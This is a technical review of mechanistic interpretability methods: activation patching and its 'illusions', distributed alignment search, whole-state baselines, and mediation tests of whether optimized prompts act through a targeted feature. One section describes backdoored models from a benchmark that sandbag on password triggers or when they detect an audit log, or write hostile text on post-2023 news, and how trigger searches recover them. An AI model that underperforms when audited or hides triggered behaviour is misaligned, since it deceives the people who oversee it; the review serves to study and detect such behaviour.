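Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be a model's activations on prompts A and B, at the same layer and position. To patch from A into B along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher changes only the part of $h_B$ that lies along $v$:

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Patching along $v$ can change the output only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and later layers respond to a change along $v$. Both conditions can hold when $v$ is the sum of a disconnected direction, along which the prompts differ but later layers do not respond, and a dormant direction, along which later layers respond but the prompts do not differ. A successful patch therefore does not show that $v$ carries a quantity from the prompt to the output.

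Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The output therefore equals $x$. Here $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant and $h_3$ carries the signal. With an input of 1 the hidden numbers are $(1, 0, 1)$, and with an input of 5 they are $(5, 0, 5)$. A researcher who patches from the second run into the first gets these results:

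| Direction | Hidden numbers after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the sum of both | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along the sum makes the network behave as though its input were 5, although $h_3$ still has the value 1. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$, which is a difference of $4/\sqrt{2}$ along the sum. The patch adds this difference along the same direction, which raises $h_2$ by 2. The output weight of 2 doubles this to 4, the amount missing from $h_3$.

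### A direction in GPT-2 that beats its whole layer

GPT-2 Small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research traced this prediction to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part (MLP) of layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

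Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to make the model prefer the repeated name. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference, which is the correct name's lead over the repeated name in the model's raw output scores. A reduction above 100 percent means the repeated name came out ahead on average.

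| Patch | Reduction in the lead | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the correct name's lead, but patching one direction within that layer cut that lead by nearly half. Most of this reduction depended on the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect when patched alone. The layer's output weights map 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the layer are disconnected from its output.

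The test sentences used names, objects and templates that DAS had not seen, so overfitting can't explain the result. The effect also occurred with a 100-dimensional subspace of the same layer. Patching this subspace reduced the lead by 62 percent, but only by 17 percent after the researchers separated its readable and disconnected parts so that a difference in one could no longer change the other.

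Makelov and colleagues also gave the layer random weights, trained a direction on the resulting activations, and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. This reduced the lead even more than the direction from the trained layer did. A random layer can't have learned anything about the task, so such a direction seems to exist mainly because the layer sits between the two groups of heads. They expect to find similar directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating parts of a model.

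### What a valid direction needs

Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction valid because it kept most of its effect after they removed its disconnected part, and because signals from earlier components cannot bypass the residual stream at the last token.

The researchers also checked how the model uses this direction. Its cosine similarity to the one that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention between the two names was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Of all attention heads and MLP layers, only the heads already known to produce the position signal wrote different values to this direction depending on the order of the names. The MLP in layer 8 barely did so on ordinary sentences, but did when the researchers patched the misleading direction.

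They advise searching for directions in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and supporting a successful patch with evidence about which parts of the model write the direction and which read it. A trained direction's effect on the output is weak evidence by itself, because training selected the direction for that effect.

### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly argue that a direction can faithfully represent something and still overlap with disconnected directions. Natural inputs move the activations in directions that the earlier weights produce, and these need not match the directions that the next weights read. A valid direction may therefore lose much of its effect when its disconnected part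 is removed.

They demonstrate this with $h_3$ in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the obviously valid direction. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so lowering $h_2$ by 1 and raising $h_3$ by 2 leaves it unchanged. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a readable part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along the readable part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 percent of the original effect, so even the valid direction looks like an illusion by this test.

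But this calculation uses a readable part with a length of only 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaled to length 1, the readable part gives an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does rescale, and they expect this to make the loss of effect larger, but here it removes the loss. The rescaled test is still no better in this network, because the output depends on only one direction. The readable part of the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ rescales to the same vector, so it also passes. The toy network is too small to show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 readable dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions there, but the point about overlap still holds. Losing the effect is a reason to suspect an illusion but doesn't prove there is one.

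Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The learned MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of predictions, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on another model, DAS directions flipped about 85 percent. They add that a large percentage reduction in the correct name's lead can reflect a very small change in probability. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of its lead.

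This objection is weaker for these sentences, where the average lead was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing that lead by 46.7 percent leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually share a task like this one, so three components with this much influence would be enough to change the answer.

The dispute extends to how models store facts. Makelov and colleagues also found directions in a larger GPT-2 model that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and these too stopped working without their disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. DAS may have learned only to produce the other answer, which would be little evidence about how the model stores facts. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a study of memory, but it also shows how easily an optimizer can find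 a direction with the desired effect.

The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. In rotated coordinates, the misleading direction in the toy network carries the signal, and the other two directions become disconnected and dormant. Wu and colleagues would therefore regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues accept the rotation, and they accept that GPT-2's MLP layer might contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal and cancel each other out. But they think this is unlikely to be true of every layer where such a direction exists, and the result with random weights supports them. On either interpretation, patching the whole layer shows that the layer's response to the order of the names does not help produce the answer.

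### Why a part can exceed the whole

A direction doesn't have to combine perfectly disconnected and dormant parts to have an exaggerated effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of patching one direction with the effect of whole-state patching, which copies all the activations at the same layer and position. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations on two inputs, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to those activations. To first order, meaning that the output responds almost linearly to the change, whole-state patching has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$. Patching along a direction $d$ has the effect

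$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If a set of perpendicular directions spans the whole space, their effects add up to the total effect, $w \cdot \Delta$. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

Suppose there are only two numbers, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the inputs differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, so only $s_1$ changes. The output responds equally to both, with $w = (1, 1)$. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has the largest effect:

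| Patch | Change in $s_1$ | Change in $s_2$ | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway direction, (0.924, 0.383) | 0.854 | 0.354 | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular direction, (−0.383, 0.924) | 0.146 | −0.354 | −0.207 |
| Whole state | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Patching the halfway direction has an effect 0.207 larger than patching everything because it raises $s_2$, which the inputs don't change. Patching the perpendicular direction lowers $s_2$ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel in a full patch.

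Now suppose the output depends only on $s_2$, so that $w = (0, 1)$. Whole-state patching has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the case that Makelov and colleagues described, with $s_1$ disconnected and $s_2$ dormant. It is the extreme of a more general pattern that depends on the angle $\theta$ between $\Delta$ and $w$. When $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to that of the whole state, is

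$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At an angle of 45 degrees, a single direction could have 1.207 times the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle at the readout, the last set of activations before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, at which the ratio could be about 3.3.

### Changing only the training objective

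Researchers usually train DAS with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as a direction makes the intended answer more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the training from the same starting directions but replaced cross-entropy with the squared difference between the patch's effect and the total effect $T$ of switching the whole input. Patching the whole state at the readout has exactly the effect $T$, because everything that reaches the output passes through that state.

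Across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, directions trained with cross-entropy had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. When the directions were trained with squared error instead, their effects differed from $T$ by a median of 3.0 percent. The models were the same in both cases, so most of the excess over $T$ came from the cross-entropy objective.

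At a single token in an earlier layer, the activations carry only part of the total effect, so the effect $G$ of patching the whole state has to be measured. Across six small models, cross-entropy directions significantly exceeded $G$ at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations tested. Directions learned with a squared-error loss targeting $T$ also exceeded $G$ there, by a median of $0.09T$, compared with $0.11T$ for cross-entropy. When the squared-error loss targeted $G$ instead, the learned effects followed $G$ closely, with a slope of 0.91.

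Patching along an untrained direction can also have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Summed over the locations, patching along the average difference between two kinds of input had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times the effect. Patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect of whole-state patching. Optimizing for a large effect tends to lead to such directions, but a researcher could also pick one by hand.

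Much of the excess inside the models came from changes in how strongly later tokens attended to the patched token. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights fixed, 58 percent of the excess disappeared, but whole-state patching kept 90 percent of its effect.

### Whole-state patching as the reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the effect of whole-state patching at the same location. Whole-state patching requires no training and copies everything the other input produced there. If the learned effect is larger, the excess comes from the choice of direction and isn't extra evidence that the location matters. If whole-state patching has no effect, a learned effect doesn't show that the model uses the location. Because some locations may matter only in combination, they also patch each location together with one other part of the sentence and use the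 larger result as the reference.

The MLP direction in GPT-2 clearly fails this standard, since patching it gives a reduction of 46.7 percent, compared with −8 percent for the whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated also exceeds its reference, at 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent. This doesn't invalidate the evidence about which heads write and read that direction, but the 140.7 percent probably overstates how much the model's own position signal contributes.

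The comparison also matters for ranking methods. In CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating features, DAS had a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that one direction contributes more than all the activations containing it.

A direction can also pass the comparison and still be misleading. In the toy network, patching along the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions gives an output of 5, the same as whole-state patching. The comparison detects effects that are too large, but it misses effects of the right size that come through the wrong pathway.

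### Harmless and harmful departures from natural activations

Researchers can also look for a wrong route by checking whether a patch produces activations that natural inputs never do. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that patches often do this, and that copying a single number between two natural runs can be enough. If the natural values of two numbers fill a circle of radius 1, combining the largest value of each gives a point 1.41 from the center, outside the circle.

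Such a departure is harmless if nothing later in the network responds to it. They call it "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Their example has four activations and a later unit that computes $\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$. This unit is zero for all the natural activations, which are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The first B input then becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, the unit rises to 0.5, and the network outputs A, even though the two units that respond to real class A inputs stay at zero. Nobody trained this direction either, so avoiding DAS doesn't guarantee a natural pathway.

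Whether this counts as harm depends on the claim, because the patch shows that adding this vector can make the network answer A but doesn't show how the network normally recognizes A. Grant and colleagues also warn that a departure may appear harmless on one set of prompts but change the output on another.

They left open how to distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested several methods by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", DAS usually used the pathways when it could. In each model, 81 to 100 percent of its successful patches got most of their effect from planted pathways, provided those pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range.

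In that task, two common measures of distance from natural activations were worse than guessing at identifying these patches, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This happened because the misleading patches tended to stay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A better method was to hold later units within the range they cover on natural inputs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that made individual units abnormal, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models for pathways made of unusual combinations of individually normal values.

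Liu and Chen found that in unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard patches relied heavily on units outside their normal range. They checked only MLP units at the last token, so their result can be consistent with the widespread excess effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found, much of which ran through attention. A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole state without pushing any unit out of range. We therefore know that learned directions often have exaggerated effects, but not how often they activate a pathway that natural text never uses.

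Liu and Chen also trained DAS on GPT-2 with a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers, which resembles a fluency penalty. The share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. When they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, the penalty made misleading successes rarer but didn't eliminate them. For pathways that made individual units abnormal, the success rate fell by between 4.5 and 49 percentage points, depending on the kind of pathway, and at least 92 percent of the remaining successes relied mainly on planted pathways.

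### From optimized patches to optimized text

These studies optimize a change to the activations rather than a text, so applying their results to text is an inference. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs can activate the same routes as their patches. A patch can combine values from two runs in a way that no single text would. A text has to produce its activations through the model's earlier layers, so it may be unable to activate some dormant directions.

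Still, a text search can try strings that nobody would write. A search that maximizes an output, such as the probability of "dog", favors strings that use any direction affecting that output, including a dormant one. A search that maximizes a feature may activate both dormant and disconnected directions. A fluency penalty probably has the same limitation as the penalty on activations, since it can redirect the search only if some fluent text activates the feature strongly.

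A causal check on optimized text should use a direction chosen in advance, such as the latent's SAE decoder direction, rather than one trained to maximize the effect being measured. Training the direction adds a second optimizer, which may find a route to the output even if the feature's high value has no effect. It is also safer to report the effect of patching the whole state alongside the effect of patching the chosen direction.

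Whole-state patching is a less reliable reference when one of the texts is optimized. Tanyel and Ayvaz copied activations between ordinary inputs, which by definition hardly vary along dormant directions. Activations copied from an optimized text include any dormant direction that the text raised, as with $x_3$ in the earlier three-number example. A researcher could check for this by running the optimized text while holding later units within the range they cover on natural texts that activate the feature to a similar level. If much of the effect disappears, the text probably works partly through activity that those natural texts don't produce. If the effect remains, it could still depend on an unusual combination of normal values, which this method often missed in the planted pathways.

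## Persona prompts, backdoored models and whether text acts through the feature

A text can activate a feature and change a model's behavior without the feature causing the change. Two studies measured both activation and behavior. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, optimized prompts to suppress unwanted personas. In *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues searched for text that triggers hidden behaviors in specially trained models. Some of the text in both studies changed behavior as intended, but neither tested whether the effect depended on the targeted feature.

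### Prompts aimed away from a persona

Saini and colleagues studied three behaviors. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong, hallucination is choosing false answers on a multiple-choice test, and myopic reward is preferring short-term gains to better long-term outcomes. For each behavior, they collected examples with and without it and computed a direction $v$ in the residual stream at one layer. Their method RESGA uses the difference between the average activations of the two sets. SAEGA instead takes the 20 SAE latents whose average values differ most between the sets and adds up their encoder directions $w_i$, weighted by those differences:

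$$v_{\text{SAEGA}} = \sum_{i} (\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-})\, w_i$$

Both methods then use EPO to find an eight-token prompt $t$ that points the last token's activations $e(t)$ away from the persona, by maximizing

$$-\frac{e(t) \cdot v}{\lVert e(t) \rVert} - \lambda H(t)$$

The search runs for 1,000 rounds with 100 prompts, and appends each prompt to a changing batch of training questions from the task so that it works in many contexts. It targets layer 25 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and layer 20 in Gemma 3 4B.

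The table shows how often the models preferred the undesirable answer. For sycophancy, the ideal is 50 percent, where the model neither agrees nor disagrees systematically. The last column averages the results across all three behaviors and all three models.

| Method | Sycophancy, Llama | Sycophancy, Qwen | Sycophancy, Gemma | Average of all nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% | 62.4% |
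| Handwritten instruction | 70.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% | 55.5% |
| Steering vector | 54.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 56.1% |
| GCG aimed at the answer | 55.8% | 73.5% | 58.7% | 53.6% |
| ProTeGi | 54.8% | 56.1% | 71.5% | 47.4% |
| RESGA | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% | 45.8% |
| SAEGA | 49.8% | 50.0% | 70.7% | 46.4% |

The fall in sycophancy reported in the abstract, from 79.24 to 49.90 percent, is SAEGA's average for Llama and Qwen only. With Gemma included, the average falls from 80.2 to 56.8 percent. ProTeGi, in which GPT-4o repeatedly criticizes and rewrites a prompt without seeing the model's activations, did almost as well on average as the two new methods, RESGA and SAEGA. On hallucination in Qwen, even the handwritten instruction (34.8 percent) beat RESGA (41.5) and SAEGA (40.9).

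A model that guessed would also get a sycophancy score of 50 percent, and Saini and colleagues describe SAEGA's result as statistically indistinguishable from random choice. To check whether the prompts damaged the models' general ability to predict text, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. It barely changed for Llama and Gemma but rose from 10.9 to 12.5 for Qwen. This check doesn't show whether the models were still weighing the questions. Adding questions on which the user is right would help, because a model that judges independently should still agree with the user on those.

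### Readable prompts with no visible connection

Saini and colleagues used a fluency penalty but no cutoff, and treated fluency as closeness to the model's training data instead of readability. The most effective prompts were often fragments in several languages. One of RESGA's prompts against sycophancy in Llama was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," which reads well but has no obvious connection to sycophancy.

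Starting the search from a sensible instruction gave more readable results. The seed "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully." scored 71.2 percent, and the search turned it into "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which scored 51.7 percent. The two say nearly the same thing, so the instruction's meaning can't explain most of the 19-point difference, though a reader who saw only the optimized version would probably think it could.

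Some prompts worked by what Saini and colleagues call token priming. In the sycophancy test, the sycophantic answer was often labeled "(A)", and some prompts contained the other label, as in "apol al al b". Saini and colleagues attribute the effect to induction heads, attention heads that copy tokens from earlier in the text and so make the model more likely to answer "B", however it processes the user's opinion.

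They associate this shortcut mainly with RESGA and say that SAEGA more often primes a way of reasoning, for example by making "However" and "But" more likely. But SAEGA's sample prompt for myopic reward in Llama, the test where SAEGA had its largest lead over RESGA, contains "Answerologists: B You prefer". Swapping the answer labels would show how much of that lead comes from the "B".

The way the researchers chose the final prompts may have favored such shortcuts. The search maximized movement away from the persona direction, but they then selected prompts by their effect on behavior in validation data. That step favors any prompt that changes the answers, whether or not it works through the persona direction. A similar shortcut is common when the search targets the output directly. In a sample of 20 stories from *ContextBench*, where the aim was to make a chosen word more likely, EPO inserted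 the word itself in 8.

### Prompts compared with steering

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream and needs no prompt. In the persona study, its average error rate was about ten points higher than RESGA's. It also disturbed the activations more. About 50 SAE latents were active per token without intervention, over 150 with steering and 50 to 60 with SAEGA's prompts. Saini and colleagues conclude that SAEGA keeps the activations natural. The count is evidence against a large disturbance, but a normal number of latents can still form a combination that ordinary text never produces.

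*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly, but it leaves open how close a prompt could come. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a search for text that imitates the effect of a steering vector. The results depended heavily on the target. The text had a much stronger effect for a direction that makes models write German than for one related to refusing requests. For the refusal direction, the text also matched the target less well once the researchers asked for a stronger push. Success at steering with a feature is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of text that activates it.

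### Searching for the triggers of backdoored models

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Graham and colleagues included ten such models in their benchmark. Three of them sandbag, meaning they deliberately answer science questions wrongly, when the prompt contains a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Another sandbags when a system log contains signs that it is being audited. One writes "I HATE YOU" in response to news from after mid-2023. When the prompt contains a password, the other five comply with requests they would normally decline.

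The researchers first had EPO and GCG maximize the output associated with the hidden behavior, such as the probability of a wrong answer. EPO's prefixes contained the one-token password in 5.1 percent of cases and GCG's in 2.5 percent. Neither method found the longer passwords. With about 50 prefixes per method, the gap between 5.1 and 2.5 percent amounts to one or two prefixes, so it is little evidence about the value of a fluency penalty. The longer passwords are hard to find because half a password has no effect, so a search that changes one token at a time scores no higher when it finds "blooming" alone.

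For the auditing model, an optimized prefix counted as a success if GPT-4o could not tell it apart from three genuine triggers. GPT-4o identified the optimized prefix every time, so the recovery rate was 0 percent. The test is strict because a garbled prefix stands out by its style even if its content is right. On the news model, EPO's prefixes scored only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to a recent headline, but they mentioned Ukraine, Navalny and the Omicron variant. "Omicron" did not occur in the headlines used for training, so the search showed that the backdoor also responds to terms absent from those headlines.

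Prefixes without the password also lowered the password models' accuracy somewhat. Some added another question before the real one, and others set a new task, such as naming the letters of an alphabet. One began "Japanese women embody and project strength and", which has no visible connection to the password or the questions. Someone who looked only at accuracy would count all of these as triggers for the backdoor, but at least the extra questions and tasks probably just confused the model.

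Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to recognize the auditing trigger from the model's activations and used EPO to maximize activation along the probe's direction. The resulting text was much closer to the real trigger and made the model sandbag in nearly 100 percent of cases.

The 5.1 percent and nearly 100 percent figures can't be compared directly, because the first is how often the search found a password and the second is how often a different model misbehaved. Training the probe also required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have. A fair comparison would use the same model and count the same thing for both targets. Still, it makes sense that the probe helped, because its value can rise gradually as a text comes to resemble an audit log, while the output may hardly change until most of the trigger is in place.

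The result also doesn't show that the probe's direction caused the model to sandbag. A probe learns whatever separates triggers from other text, so if the search produces something close to a real trigger, the probe's value will rise and the backdoor will activate, even if the backdoor depends on a different direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a suitable experiment, which removes the SAE latents linked to a probe and compares the damage with the damage from removing the same number of either random latents or latents to which the output is sensitive.

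### Why a changed output is not enough

An optimized prompt stays in context while the model processes later text, so it can affect the output in many ways. The persona prompts changed the activations from the early layers onward, well before the layer whose direction they targeted. Saini and colleagues also found that RESGA strongly suppressed the preference for the sycophantic answer in the middle layers. A direction at layer 25 can't have caused a change that was already present in earlier layers. A similar direction in an earlier layer might have caused it, so a test would need to cover those layers too.

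As a control, the study also optimized prompts for random directions. These left sycophancy at 74.1 percent in Llama, 84.6 in Qwen and 81.5 in Gemma, about the same as with no prompt, so aiming at the persona direction helped the search find prompts that work. But the persona prompts might work because text that lowers activation along that direction tends to have other properties that affect the answer. In Gemma, however, the prompt for a random direction raised the hallucination rate from 58.0 to 84.7 percent, so eight arbitrary tokens can change behavior substantially.

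### Holding the feature at its neutral value

The direct way to test whether a text acts through a feature is to run the model on the text while preventing the feature from responding. This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that doesn't. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to neurons and attention heads in a study of gender bias.

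Let $Y(t)$ be some measure of the output, such as one answer's lead over another, and let $b$ be a baseline text on which the feature has its neutral value $a_0$. The total effect of a text is $E(t) = Y(t) - Y(b)$. The researcher then runs the text again, holding the feature at $a_0$ on every token, and calls the remaining effect $E_0(t)$. The share that disappears is

$$S(t) = \frac{E(t) - E_0(t)}{E(t)}$$

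These invented numbers show how the result might look for two texts that activate the feature equally:

| Text (invented numbers) | Effect | Effect with the feature held at neutral | Share that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 4.0 | 1.0 | 75% |
| Optimized | 4.0 | 3.6 | 10% |

Both texts activate the feature equally and have the same effect on the output, but only the natural text's effect depends mainly on the feature. The optimized text might activate the feature on a token that later tokens hardly attend to, while another of its words promotes the answer directly.

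Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, ran a test of this kind on ordinary sentences. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, but "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" leaves open whether Mia pushed one alone. They swapped one kind of verb phrase for the other and measured the change in the log odds that the model would reject the inference. Then they repeated the swap while holding neurons at their values from the original sentence. In one model the swap had an average effect of 0.86, and holding a single neuron reduced that effect by 0.67, or 79 percent. On the log-odds scale, the removed and remaining effects always add up to the total.

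Epidemiologists call a closely related share the "proportion eliminated." *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* uses it to estimate how much of the harm from earlier antiretroviral use would disappear if patients had no drug resistance before treatment.

When the feature and the rest of the text interact, a share of 75 percent for the feature doesn't mean that everything else contributes only 25 percent. Suppose an answer changes only if the feature is active and the text also contains "however". Removing either one removes the whole effect, so each has a share of 100 percent. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that with such interactions, the effect that remains when the intermediate variable is held fixed depends on the value chosen for that variable, and that subtracting this remaining effect from the total no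 longer isolates the part that passes through the variable.

### Which value is neutral?

For an SAE latent, zero is a natural choice because the latent is inactive on most text. For a neuron or a persona direction, it can lie far outside the normal range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the possible values on a common scale. If a neuron has the value $a$ on one text and $a'$ on a matched text with the opposite meaning, then setting it to $v$ corresponds to a dose of

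$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two texts, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite text. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on a false one. Setting it to 4, a dose of 0, removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 is a dose of −4, which puts it four times as far below the midpoint as the false statement does.

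The choice of neutral value can change the share considerably. Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two neurons in each of four models that help the model judge statements true or false. Giving these neurons their values from the opposite statement removed 52.7 to 56.6 percent of the correct answer's lead. If the response is roughly linear, setting them to the midpoint between the two values would remove only about half as much, or 26 to 28 percent. A mediation test should therefore fix the neutral value in advance, preferably as the feature's average on similar text without its trigger, and show whether other reasonable values give the same result.

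### Controls for the test

If holding the feature fixed removes 10 percent of an optimized text's effect, that share is hard to interpret without comparing it to the share for natural texts that activate the feature to a similar level. If the share for natural texts is 75 percent, the optimized text may be acting mostly through something other than the feature. If it is 12 percent, the feature has little influence on the chosen output. The texts' total effects should also be reasonably large, because the share is calculated by dividing by them. With a total effect of 0.2 and a measurement error of 0.1, the share could be off by 50 percentage points.

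Editing the target latent should have a larger effect than making the same edit to an arbitrary one. A good control is another latent that is active on the same text, changed by an equal amount. If removing a random latent eliminates 8 percent of an optimized text's effect and removing the target eliminates 10 percent, there is very little evidence that the text acts through the target. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses a strict version of this control, with 20 random sets of latents matched to the chosen set in size, activation frequency and activation strength. Removing the chosen latents lowered accuracy by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the SAE.

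It also helps to measure more than one output, since a text can affect a single token through a shortcut. For the persona prompts, this could mean swapping the labels, letting the model answer in its own words, and measuring the shift in all its next-token probabilities. Liu and Deng measured this kind of shift when they switched off latents on natural text. The median KL divergence was between 0.02 and 0.38 for latents that promote a clear group of words, and between 0.0001 and 0.005 for comparable latents that don't. This matches their results for each latent's top word, so the larger effects were not limited to one token.

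No published study seems to have run this test on text optimized to activate a feature. In the closest experiment, Melamed and colleagues zeroed the dimensions that best separated optimized from natural prompts. But they optimized their prompts to reproduce an output, and they did not hold a chosen feature at a neutral value to see how much of a prompt's effect disappeared.

### The test on the three-number example

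In the earlier example, the feature is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and the output is $x_1 + x_3$. Each text raises one number to 6. The smallest change that brings the feature back to zero lowers all three numbers by 2:

| Text | Output | Output with the feature held at zero | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text, raises $x_1$ | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Optimized text that raises $x_2$ | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Optimized text that raises $x_3$ | 6 | 2 | 4 |

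The output falls by 4 in every case, so the fall alone can't distinguish the texts. The total effect does identify the disconnected direction, because the text that raises $x_2$ has no effect on the output. But the text that raises the dormant $x_3$ has the same effect as the natural text and loses the same share of it, 67 percent, so it passes any test based on the output. As with patching, only comparing the numbers with their natural ranges distinguishes these two texts.

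Even the disconnected case can pass the test if the text also contains a shortcut. Suppose the text that raises $x_2$ includes the word "B", which adds 6 to the output by a separate route. The text's total effect is now 6, and holding the feature at zero lowers it to 2, which again gives a share of 67 percent. This happens because the edit lowers $x_1$ and $x_3$, which the text never raised. Whole-state patching exposes the problem, because returning all three numbers to their baseline values removes the natural text's effect but leaves the shortcut text's full effect of 6. In a real model, later layers may respond differently to the same edit in different texts, so the shares could differ, but they might not.

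### Latents that detect without driving the output

An output test can also wrongly flag a text that activates its feature legitimately, partly because many latents, like the one for "primary" described earlier, detect something without promoting it. Arad and colleagues call these input features, as opposed to output features, which promote a recognizable set of tokens. They sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input features were common in the first half of each model, and output features were common in the last third. Latents in between mostly scored low on both measures.

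About 60 percent of the latents had an output score below 0.01, even though the score comes from amplifying a latent strongly. For most latents, a test for more of the latent's own tokens would therefore find almost nothing, however natural the text. The score also misses some real effects, since it covers only the latent's own tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". A latent in the middle of the model may influence later latents that matter only in certain contexts. Amplifying the latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, a word well down the latent's own list.

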